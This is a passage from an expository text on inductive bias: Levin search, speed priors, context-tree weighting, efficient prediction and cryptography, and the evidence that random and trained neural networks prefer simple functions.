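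Putnam's argument gives a sequence that this mixture fails to predict. The program for that sequence may be quite short, since it only has to state the two limits and then carry out the calculation. But it has to run every program in the mixture to produce each digit, which takes far more than the permitted number of steps. A mixture with a time limit therefore fails on some sequences that are simple but slow to generate.

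Leonid Levin proposed a way to search without fixing either limit in advance. In phase $i$ of Levin search, each self-delimiting program of $\ell \le i$ bits runs for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so a program one bit longer gets half the time. By Kraft's inequality, each phase takes at most $2^i$ steps in total. A program that prints the data in $t$ steps therefore finishes by phase $\ell + \log_2 t$, rounded up. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define Levin's complexity $Kt(x)$ as the smallest value of $\ell + \log_2 t$ over all programs that print $x$. Unlike $K(x)$, it is computable, because the search always ends.

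Adding up the phases shows that Levin search finds an $\ell$-bit program that runs for $t$ steps within about $4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps. No other search can be faster by more than a constant factor, but the constant is enormous. For a 40-bit program that runs for a thousand steps, the limit is $2^{51}$ steps, which would take 26 days at a billion steps a second. For a 60-bit program with the same running time, the limit would be about 75,000 years. Levin search also returns only one program, and it requires a way to check each candidate, for example by comparing its output with the data.

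A speed prior applies the same trade-off to the whole mixture. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \text{ minimal for } x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data in $2^{50}$ steps and a 130-bit program prints them in $2^{10}$. The first program has about a billion times the weight of the second in $M$, but the second has 1,024 times the weight of the first in the speed prior.

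Keeping a single term of the sum gives a guarantee for deterministic sequences. If an $\ell$-bit program prints the first $n$ digits in $t(n)$ steps, the speed prior's total loss on them is at most $\ell + \log_2 t(n)$ bits. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this is about 140 bits after a million digits. The bound is no longer constant, but it grows slowly enough that the average loss per digit still goes to zero.

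The same inequality shows which sequences the speed prior predicts badly. Because the prior is computable, there is a computable sequence $z$ on which its log loss over the first $n$ digits is at least $n$ bits. The inequality then gives $\ell + \log_2 t(n) \ge n$, so any $\ell$-bit program for $z$ needs at least $2^{n-\ell}$ steps to produce $n$ digits. Nobody could generate more than a short stretch of such a sequence beyond the first $\ell$ digits, so the loss of universality looks much less serious than Putnam's argument alone suggests.

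But the speed prior is very slow to compute. Filan, Leike and Hutter showed that their version predicts well whenever a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$). Their method of computing it takes doubly exponential time, and they proved that no method can compute it in polynomial time. Putnam's argument shows that any predictor with this guarantee must take more than polynomial time. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, so does the program for its $z$, so the predictor fails on a sequence that is practical to generate.

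### Settling for one short description

Minimum description length avoids the sum over programs by choosing one hypothesis. If the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, no algorithm can always find the shortest description, since its length would give us $K$, which is uncomputable. In practice, people choose a restricted code and search it imperfectly.

An imperfect search doesn't invalidate the generalisation bound for description length, because the bound holds for every hypothesis at once, including whichever one the search finds. If the search misses the 1,000-bit hypothesis in the earlier example and returns one of 1,500 bits with the same training error, the bound on the gap between training error and true error rises from about 0.059 to about 0.072. Each extra bit loosens the bound, but we can calculate it without knowing how many extra bits there are.

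Choosing a single description preserves less of Solomonoff induction when the task is to predict a sequence. The forecaster risks an infinite loss, and when the chosen hypothesis fails, the forecaster can't switch to one that its search never finds. Its regret is therefore bounded only relative to hypotheses that the search reliably finds.

### Context-tree weighting

We can compute a mixture exactly and quickly if we restrict the hypotheses enough. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, does this for sources where the next digit's probability depends on a limited number of preceding digits.

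The smallest case has two models. The memoryless model treats the digits as tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. The other uses one coin after a 0 and another after a 1. Each coin's forecast comes from its own past results. If a coin has produced a 1 in $b$ of $N$ tosses, the probability of another 1 is $(b + \tfrac12)/(N+1)$. This is Laplace's rule, but adding half an imaginary result of each kind instead of one.

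Suppose the data are 01010101, with a 1 just before them. These are the probabilities that each model gives to the digits that appear:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Uses previous digit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each row gives the data a probability of about 0.00107 under the memoryless model and about 0.0748 under the model that uses the previous digit. With equal prior weights, the second model has about 98.6% of the posterior. The probability that the next digit is 0 is 0.9 under that model, 0.5 under the memoryless model, and about 0.89 under the mixture.

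Longer memories produce a tree of contexts. A model can use one digit of memory after a 0, say, and three digits after a 1, so there are many ways to prune the tree. There are 5 models with at most two digits of memory, 26 with at most three, and about 210 billion with at most six. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. For each context $s$, it calculates

$$P_w(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} P_c(s) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w(0s)\, P_w(1s)$$

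where $P_c(s)$ is the probability that a single coin gives to the digits that followed $s$, and $0s$ and $1s$ are the contexts that look one digit further back. At the maximum depth, $P_w(s)$ is just $P_c(s)$. Each half of the formula corresponds to a decision either to stop at $s$ or to look further back, so multiplying out the formula gives every pruned tree, and trees with more branches generally get less weight. A new digit affects only the contexts that match the recent past, so with a maximum depth of $D$ there are only $D+1$ values to update.

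This mixture keeps an explicit regret guarantee. In the two-model example, its loss over a million digits exceeds that of the best pair of fixed biases, chosen in hindsight, by at most about 22 bits. However, it can no longer learn most computable patterns. For example, a short program generates the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. But once a run is longer than $D$, the visible context is all zeros and contains no information about when the next 1 is due.

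In 2011, Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues used a version of context-tree weighting to build a working approximation to AIXI. Their agent used the trees to learn a model of its surroundings, then chose actions by simulating randomly sampled futures. It learned small games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified poker from experience alone, and made progress on a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. The agent was practical because its designers gave up universality and chose a class of models suited to such tasks.

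### Efficient prediction and cryptography

A fast method might still cover every source that has a short, fast program. In their October 2026 survey, Goldberg and colleagues present another 2026 paper's theorem that such a method exists if a certain compression problem is easy.

The problem concerns $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. The assumption is that some randomised algorithm $A$, whose running time is polynomial in $t$ and the length of $x$, satisfies the following for every string $x$ of length $n$ and every $t$:

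$$\Pr\big[\,K(x) \le A(x,t) \le K^t(x) + O(\log n)\,\big] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The term $O(\log n)$ stands for an error of at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$. Brute force can find $K^t(x)$ exactly, but trying every program takes exponential time. The assumption is that a fast algorithm can get within that error.

In the prediction task, an unknown randomised program of at most $s$ bits runs for at most $t$ steps and prints $m$ blocks of $n$ bits each. The learner sees the blocks before a randomly chosen position and must produce a random guess for the next one. For any event, the probability under its guesses must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. The learner may fail with probability at most $\delta$ over the choice of position and data. Under the assumption, a randomised algorithm can do this in time polynomial in $n$, $m$, $s$, $t$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, provided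 that $m$ is at least about $n^2 s\,\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Without a limit on computing time, Solomonoff induction needs only about $s\,\varepsilon^{-2}\delta^{-1}$ blocks. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, it needs on the order of $1000s$ blocks, compared with $10^{11}n^2s$ for the efficient method. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

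The method replaces $M$ with the output distribution of a universal machine that runs on random bits and stops after $t$ steps. Conditioning this distribution on the whole past can take time exponential in $s$. The difficulty comes from what Goldberg and colleagues call computational depth, which is large when data have a much shorter description without a time limit than with one.

The method divides the past into large sections. The machine can read all the completed sections as side information, much as $M^q$ reads its second tape, and the method conditions only on the part of the current section seen so far. The total depth is at most about $s$, plus a multiple of $\log t$ for each section. With enough sections, the average depth is therefore only a multiple of $\log t$, and time exponential in the average depth is polynomial in $t$. The excess log loss per section is also a multiple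 of $\log t$, so if the sections are long enough, the average excess per forecast is small and most forecasts are accurate. Putting the whole past in the side information wouldn't work, because each forecast could then incur the full $\log t$.

Most cryptographers would expect the assumption to be false. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and Goldberg and colleagues note that the assumption rules out even a weak form of them. Private-key cryptography depends on such functions. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

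If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, and no efficient learner comes close to $M$ on all sequences that short, fast programs generate. Suppose a generator has 1,000 bits of code and a 256-bit seed. The total loss of $M$ on its output is at most about 1,256 bits, because a program of roughly that length prints the whole string. An efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than a loss of 1 bit per digit, since any real advantage would give it a way to tell the string from coin tosses.

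*Learning with Simulators* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty with a method that needs only approximate samples from the time-bounded universal distribution, not the probability of any particular string. Sampling is easy because we can feed random bits to the machine, whereas an efficient way to calculate the probabilities exists, roughly, if and only if one-way functions do not. Goldberg and colleagues also point out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. A network that learns to recognise photographs or continue English text doesn't have to predict the output of a cipher, so the hardness of the general problem doesn't rule out a preference for short programs on the data the network encounters.

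## The preference for simple functions in random neural networks

Training starts from random weights, so untrained networks are one place to look for a bias toward simple functions. If random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, a network has something like a prior before it sees any data. Whether training then picks functions in proportion to that prior is a separate question, discussed later.

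### From weights to functions

A network with a single input $x$, either 0 or 1, is enough to show the effect. It outputs 1 if $wx+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise, where $w$ is a weight and $b$ is an offset that applies whatever the input is. Only four functions are possible. If we draw $w$ and $b$ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, they come up with these probabilities:

| Function | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Probability |
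|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

Both outputs depend on $b$, so they tend to agree. Each constant function takes up three times as much of the weight space as copying or reversing does. Picking functions at random, instead of weights, would give each of the four functions a probability of 1/4.

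*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. In a large network, enormous numbers of settings produce the same function. The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes $f$.

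The bias gets much stronger with more inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) recount an exact result for a single unit with random weights and no offset, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. Seven inputs that are each 0 or 1 give 128 input patterns. The unit always outputs 0 when all seven inputs are 0, so the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to 127. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. This matches the probability that all seven weights are negative, which is the only way the unit can compute that function. A uniform choice among all $2^{128}$ functions of seven inputs would give it a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

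### The coding-theorem bound

For universal machines, Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that probability and program length nearly determine each other. Let $P_U(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine with self-delimiting programs, fed random bits, prints $x$ and halts. Levin's coding theorem is that, for some constant $c$ that depends on the machine but not on $x$,

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P_U(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c}$$

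The lower bound holds because the random bits might form the shortest program for $x$. The upper bound is harder to prove. It means that even if many longer programs also print $x$, they can't make it much more probable than its shortest program alone does.

A neural network isn't a universal machine, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, showed that a version of the upper bound holds for ordinary computable maps. For a network, the inputs to the map are weight settings, stored to some fixed precision, and the outputs are functions. A program could run the map on every input and tabulate how often each output occurs. From that table, it could build a self-delimiting code that gives each output $x$ a string of about $\log_2(1/P(x))$ bits. The program and the string together determine $x$, so

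$$K(x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)} + K(\text{map}) + c$$

The tabulation would take impractically long, but $K$ does not depend on running time. A function that appears once in a thousand draws can therefore be described by about 10 bits plus a program that simulates the network, and that program is the same for every function.

As we saw earlier, any prior favours short codes in some language, so it matters which language this is. The language here has a short interpreter if the architecture and the rule for drawing weights are easy to describe. That makes the result more informative than the general fact.

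To get a formula that they could test, Dingle and colleagues replaced $K$ with a computable estimate $\tilde K$ and absorbed the unknown terms into two constants:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

They estimate $a$ by dividing the logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of $\tilde K$, and assume $b$ is roughly zero unless sampled data suggest otherwise.

Their estimate $\tilde K$ is based on Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of data compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred before. The score is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For 128 alternating bits, the words are 0, 1 and one long repetition of the earlier digits, so the score is 3 × 7 = 21. A string of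 128 zeros scores 7 by a special rule, and a typical string of 128 coin flips scores well over 100.

The bound has five conditions. The map must be much simpler than a typical output. It must have many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs so that probabilities can vary. It must be nonlinear, because a linear map can't favour any output. Its outputs must not be mainly pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, which have short programs but which a compressor can't distinguish from random ones.

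The first condition is the most important one. Dingle and colleagues tested it with a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and outputs a 1 wherever the result is zero or more. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs account for over half the inputs, so the map is strongly biased, but the probable outputs are no simpler than the others. The matrix holds 1,024 random bits and each output has only 32, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues built matrices from shifted copies of a single row, simplicity bias appeared only if that row was very simple.

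Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet the conditions. A short program can read a list of weights, put them into the network and evaluate it on every input. With $n$ binary inputs, the length of that program grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while a typical function takes $2^n$ bits to write down. This is convincing for large $n$, but with seven inputs a function takes only 128 bits. A program that simulates a network probably takes more than that in any ordinary language, so the derivation gives no guarantee. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in such derivations are hard to bound, and conjecture that the formula also works outside the range where they can prove it.

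The bound also does not imply that a map is biased. A map that produced all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would satisfy it, since none of them needs a description much longer than 128 bits. We therefore have to measure how strongly a network prefers simple functions.

### Simple functions that are also improbable

Levin's lower bound has no counterpart for neural networks. When a universal machine is given random input, any output with a short program appears fairly often, because that program is itself a possible input. Random weights are not programs in this sense, so a function can have a short program and still occupy a tiny region of the space of weights.

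Mingard and colleagues give an example with five inputs, where each function is written as a string of its outputs for the 32 input patterns in order. The string 1001 repeated eight times is the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. This function never appeared in $10^8$ random networks. The string 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth input, has the same Lempel–Ziv score. A single unit can copy an input, but no single weighted sum can test whether two inputs are equal.

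Such cases are common in other maps too, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists them as one way simplicity bias differs from Levin's theorem. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows why they can't account for much of the total probability. Outputs far below the bound come from inputs that are simpler than average, and these are rare because most inputs are complex. A function produced by randomly drawn weights will therefore usually have a probability near the bound, but a simple function chosen in advance may have a probability far below it.

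Unlike the Solomonoff prior, whose dominance guarantees every computable hypothesis a minimum weight, a random network guarantees no minimum weight, even for functions it can compute.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured $P(f)$ for a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. Its units used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They drew up to $10^{10}$ sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the thousandth in about one draw in 90,000. Across all $2^{128}$ functions, the formula's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but sampling could reach only the first ten or so.

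All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. This required a separate check because Zipf's law describes how fast the probabilities fall, not which functions are most probable. The law would still hold if the simplest functions swapped probabilities with the most complicated ones.

These measurements couldn't show that the preference for simplicity made networks generalise, since another property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025) by varying the strength of the preference. They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. This network can compute all the $2^{128}$ functions.

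The spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, determines how the difference between two inputs changes as they pass through a deep tanh network. In the ordered regime, where $\sigma_w$ is small, the difference shrinks from layer to layer until it almost disappears. In the chaotic regime, where $\sigma_w$ is large, even a small difference grows until the two outputs are unrelated. The 2023 preprint proves that as width, depth and $\sigma_w$ all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses, so $P(f)$ is uniform and the network has no inductive bias. The transition between the regimes is at $\sigma_w = 1$ for an infinitely deep network, but it is gradual for a network with ten layers.

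Mingard and colleagues compared networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, where the prior resembles that of a ReLU network, and $\sigma_w = 8$. The network with $\sigma_w = 8$ still favours simple functions, and its simplest are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so the simplest functions each have a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

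Such a large preference isn't enough because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If each instead has a probability proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability at each level grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions that are 100 bits more complex are collectively about a million times as probable. The measured totals were nearly flat across levels of complexity for $\sigma_w = 1$ and heavily weighted towards complex functions for $\sigma_w = 8$.

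Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 input patterns, until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of gradient training that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit each such training set, and a third learner picked one of them at random.

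The article presents the error rates as plots. The learner with no bias stayed at the 50% expected from guessing, whatever the target function was. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ made significantly fewer errors than the one with $\sigma_w = 8$. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. The functions they learned differed in the way their priors would suggest:

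| | $\sigma_w = 1$ | $\sigma_w = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of random networks | Spread almost evenly | Mostly high |
| Most common function after training on 64 patterns | Usually simpler than the target | Usually more complex than the target |
| Complexity of solutions in 10,000 samples, after training on 100 patterns | None above about 70 | None below about 70 |

In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. For the unbiased learner, the error grew in proportion to the limit. For the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever used the extra functions. The network could have fitted anything, so this is the soft bias described earlier.

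### Predicting what a trained network will find

If training picks functions in proportion to the prior, we can predict its results with Bayes' rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this probability is about 0.13 for a function that is wrong on 4 of the 128 patterns, and about $2^{-64}$ for one that is wrong on half of them.

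Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and estimated the posterior for each group as

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle$$

where $S$ is the training set and the average is over the five functions at that complexity with the fewest errors. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. They compared this prediction with the complexities that trained networks actually reached, for three targets, several sizes of training set and both values of $\sigma_w$. The predicted distributions followed the main trends in the measured ones. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

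The same reasoning gives a limit on the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that depends on $P(S)$, the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. If we draw a function from the prior, keeping only functions that fit all $m$ examples, its expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

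With $m = 64$ and $\delta = 0.01$, if a randomly drawn network fits the data with probability $P(S) = 2^{-20}$, the expected error is at most 31%. Under a uniform prior, $P(S)$ is $2^{-64}$ and the bound rises to 57%, which guarantees nothing better than guessing. This bound resembles the earlier one from description length, but it counts the probability of all the functions that fit the data, not just one.

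For images, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose as they increased $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers, both of which move a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They couldn't calculate posteriors for these networks, so the only evidence here is that the pattern looks the same.

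### What the referees questioned

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee recommended rejection, mainly because nobody uses a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and suggested that the title should mention only that case. The authors replied that they had deliberately chosen a simplified model, as physicists do when they use the Ising model, a grid of interacting up-or-down spins, to study magnetism. They also added an experiment with 128 inputs, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ didn't generalise on either.

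A second referee, who supported publication, asked twice for a statistical test of the claim that the predicted and measured distributions were similar. The authors added statistical comparisons in the last revision.

The third referee objected, more fundamentally, that existing theory can already be used to calculate how well very wide networks generalise, because they behave like kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. The reply was that the theory gives the error once we know how well the kernel matches the target, but doesn't explain why kernels derived from networks match so many real targets. The referee also asked about values of $\sigma_w$ below 1. For ten layers, the distribution over complexity stayed roughly flat there and began to change appreciably only at about 1.5.

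The reply about model systems seems fair for the general question of why a network that can memorise doesn't always do so. It is weaker support for the formula $2^{-K}$, which could be checked closely only in the small system. The referees didn't raise the problem that increasing $\sigma_w$ makes a network's functions harder to compress and also makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input. A preference for functions that vary slowly would therefore explain these experiments about as well as a preference for short programs would.

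### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Drawing random weights until a neural network fits the data can work, even though drawing random functions until one fits doesn't help a learner, as we saw earlier.

Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability $p$. A function with a true error above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Among the random networks that fit all the examples, the expected share with an error above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most

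$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p}$$

If $p$ is $2^{-1000}$, about 13,600 examples are enough to reduce the share with an error above 5% to less than one in a hundred. The number of weights affects this calculation only through $p$.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that this effect can be small. They assume that some narrow network, the teacher, agrees with all the labels. In a much wider student network, a function that needs few weights leaves most of the student's weights free to vary, so many settings compute it. A random student that fits the data therefore typically generalises well once the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of non-redundant weights in the teacher, and the student's own size matters much less.

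This explains how a flat distribution over weights can produce a strong preference over functions without gradient training. It also answers the puzzle of random labels, because no narrow teacher agrees with them. But it is an assumption about the world that real data have a narrow teacher, like the assumption that they have a short description in a chosen code. The theorem also measures simplicity by the number of weights a function needs in a particular kind of network, which needn't match the length of the function's shortest program. A later section covers Musat's negative result on priors over weights.

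### Activation functions

A network's activation function is the operation it applies after each weighted sum. The choice between, for example, ReLU and tanh affects the bias toward simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) compared random networks with different activation functions using three measures of complexity: how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well the list of inputs and outputs compresses.

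Only ReLU networks kept their preference for simple functions at every depth and every size of weights. Part of the reason is that doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. In a network without offsets, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number therefore rescales the final output without changing its sign, so the network classifies every input as before. Tanh lacks this property because large weights push it towards its flat ends, where it acts like a switch.

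Two other common components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values in each layer), also contribute to the bias. With other activation functions, changing the size of the weights made the bias stronger or weaker, and a network built directly from waves of different frequencies had no such bias. Designers can adjust the bias to help a network learn complex functions, such as modular arithmetic, or to make it less likely to rely on a simple but misleading cue.

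The preference for simple functions therefore comes from design choices that people kept because they worked, and isn't a general consequence of having many weights. *Neural Redshift* suggests that this preference may be one reason for ReLU's success. Even a good match between the complexity an architecture favours and the complexity of the target function isn't enough for generalisation, because two architectures with the same overall complexity score can favour visibly different kinds of function.

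### What a compressor can detect

Most of this evidence uses a compressor to measure simplicity. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that this is a weak test. Compressors of the Lempel–Ziv family detect repeated stretches. A string with many repetitions has a short program, but so do the digits of π and the output of a pseudorandom generator, and a compressor treats both as random. If a learner good at finding statistical regularity agrees with such a compressor, the agreement may show only that both detect repetition. Any good approximation to Solomonoff induction would pass this test, but so would many methods that have little else in common with it.

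They support this with context-tree weighting, the fast mixture over limited memories described earlier. In their experiments it compressed sequences substantially better than a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but it was no better at extrapolating beyond the data's range or at recovering the exact rule that generated the sequences. They propose a stronger test, comparing sequences that a compressor shrinks equally well but that have generating programs of different lengths.

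One reply is that the results don't depend on the compressor. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that $P(f)$ also falls as the smallest logical expression for a function gets larger, and as its output becomes more sensitive to changes in the input, by two measures. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a discrete type of network whose architectures correspond one to one with logical formulas of the form "these inputs are on and those are off, or…". The prior over these networks exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and no compressor is involved. The preference also remains among functions with the same number of 1s in their output. For example, of all the functions that output 1 for exactly half the inputs, the alternating one is much more common than average.

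These results show that the bias is not an artefact of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm. They don't fully answer the objection, because alternation is itself a form of repetition, and logical formulas of this kind are a far more limited language than programs.

A better reply is that compressors can greatly overestimate $K$ but not greatly underestimate it, because a compressed length is an upper bound on $K$, apart from the size of the decompressor. If common functions compress well, that is therefore sound evidence that they have short programs, as the coding-theorem bound also predicts for simple architectures. The objection applies to the converse claim, that functions with short programs are common even when they show no statistical regularity. Solomonoff's prior gives such functions high probability, but ordinary compressors don't give them short compressed lengths.

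Sampling can't settle that converse claim, because a function that looks random to a compressor would have to be vastly more probable than average to appear even once in $10^{10}$ draws from $2^{128}$ functions. Researchers could instead estimate $P(f)$ using the Gaussian-process approximation that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to larger networks, and compare functions with equal compressed lengths but different program lengths. Random networks rarely produce the function that tests whether two inputs are equal, although it is short in almost any programming language. This suggests that the correspondence would fail for at least some of the functions compared.

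## What gradient training adds to the preference

The preference for simple functions in random networks matters in practice only if it carries over to trained networks. It might not, because gradient training could reach some functions far more often than their share of the weight space would suggest.

In one simple case, training gives exactly the same result as Bayesian sampling. Suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its single training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 5, so every point on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fits. The gradient of the squared error is at right angles to this line, so training moves the weights straight to the line without changing their position along it. If the starting weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the final weights have the same distribution as random draws from that bell curve that land on the line. But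 if training starts from zero, it always ends at (2, 1), the smallest weights that fit.

In a network with several layers, the gradient's direction depends on the current weights, so this argument no longer works and researchers have to compare training with sampling by experiment.

### Volume or selection

According to the volume hypothesis, the weight settings that generalise fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any method of finding a fit would be likely to find one that generalises. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose state the hypothesis as a claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces.

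Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, takes the rival view that most solutions that fit the data generalise badly, but gradient-based algorithms are biased towards the ones that generalise well. For example, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary furthest from the nearest examples.

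In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, not a separate explanation. A function's volume, meaning its share of the weight space, depends only on the network, but whether the function generalises depends on the correct answers for new inputs. A large volume therefore helps only when the target function is simple for that network.

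### Training compared with Bayesian sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and stopped when the network made no training errors. They repeated this from a million random starting points and recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. Each pattern of labels counted as one function, so there were $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior of a Gaussian process, which stands in for an infinitely wide random network.

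The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results from both methods, and the two probabilities for each of these functions were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for sampling. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. The correlation was also strong for other optimisers, for convolutional networks (a design suited to images) on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's bias before training is the main reason it generalises, and that the choice of optimiser has a secondary effect.

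The number $10^{30}$ makes the agreement seem more surprising than it is. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so two methods with about the same error rate as each other on each of the 100 images will give every function a similar probability. The evidence is therefore agreement on about 100 error rates.

The experiment also favoured agreement by using wide networks. As a network gets wider, training changes each weight less, and the output depends almost linearly on the changes, as in the two-weight example. But width can't be the whole explanation. About a third of the ordinary training runs produced functions that a standard approximation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks never produced, so the approximation matched the ordinary runs less well than the Bayesian samples did.

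### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test, called guess and check, is to draw random weights until a network fits the data. It works only for tiny training sets, because a random function fits 16 two-class examples about once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples about once in four billion.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that guess and check was about as accurate as SGD. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from two classes. The network could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

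However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. They acknowledged that SGD would otherwise have done much better, because most of the networks found by guessing had higher losses. If gradient training improves generalisation partly by reaching a lower loss, this comparison removes some of the effect it was meant to measure.

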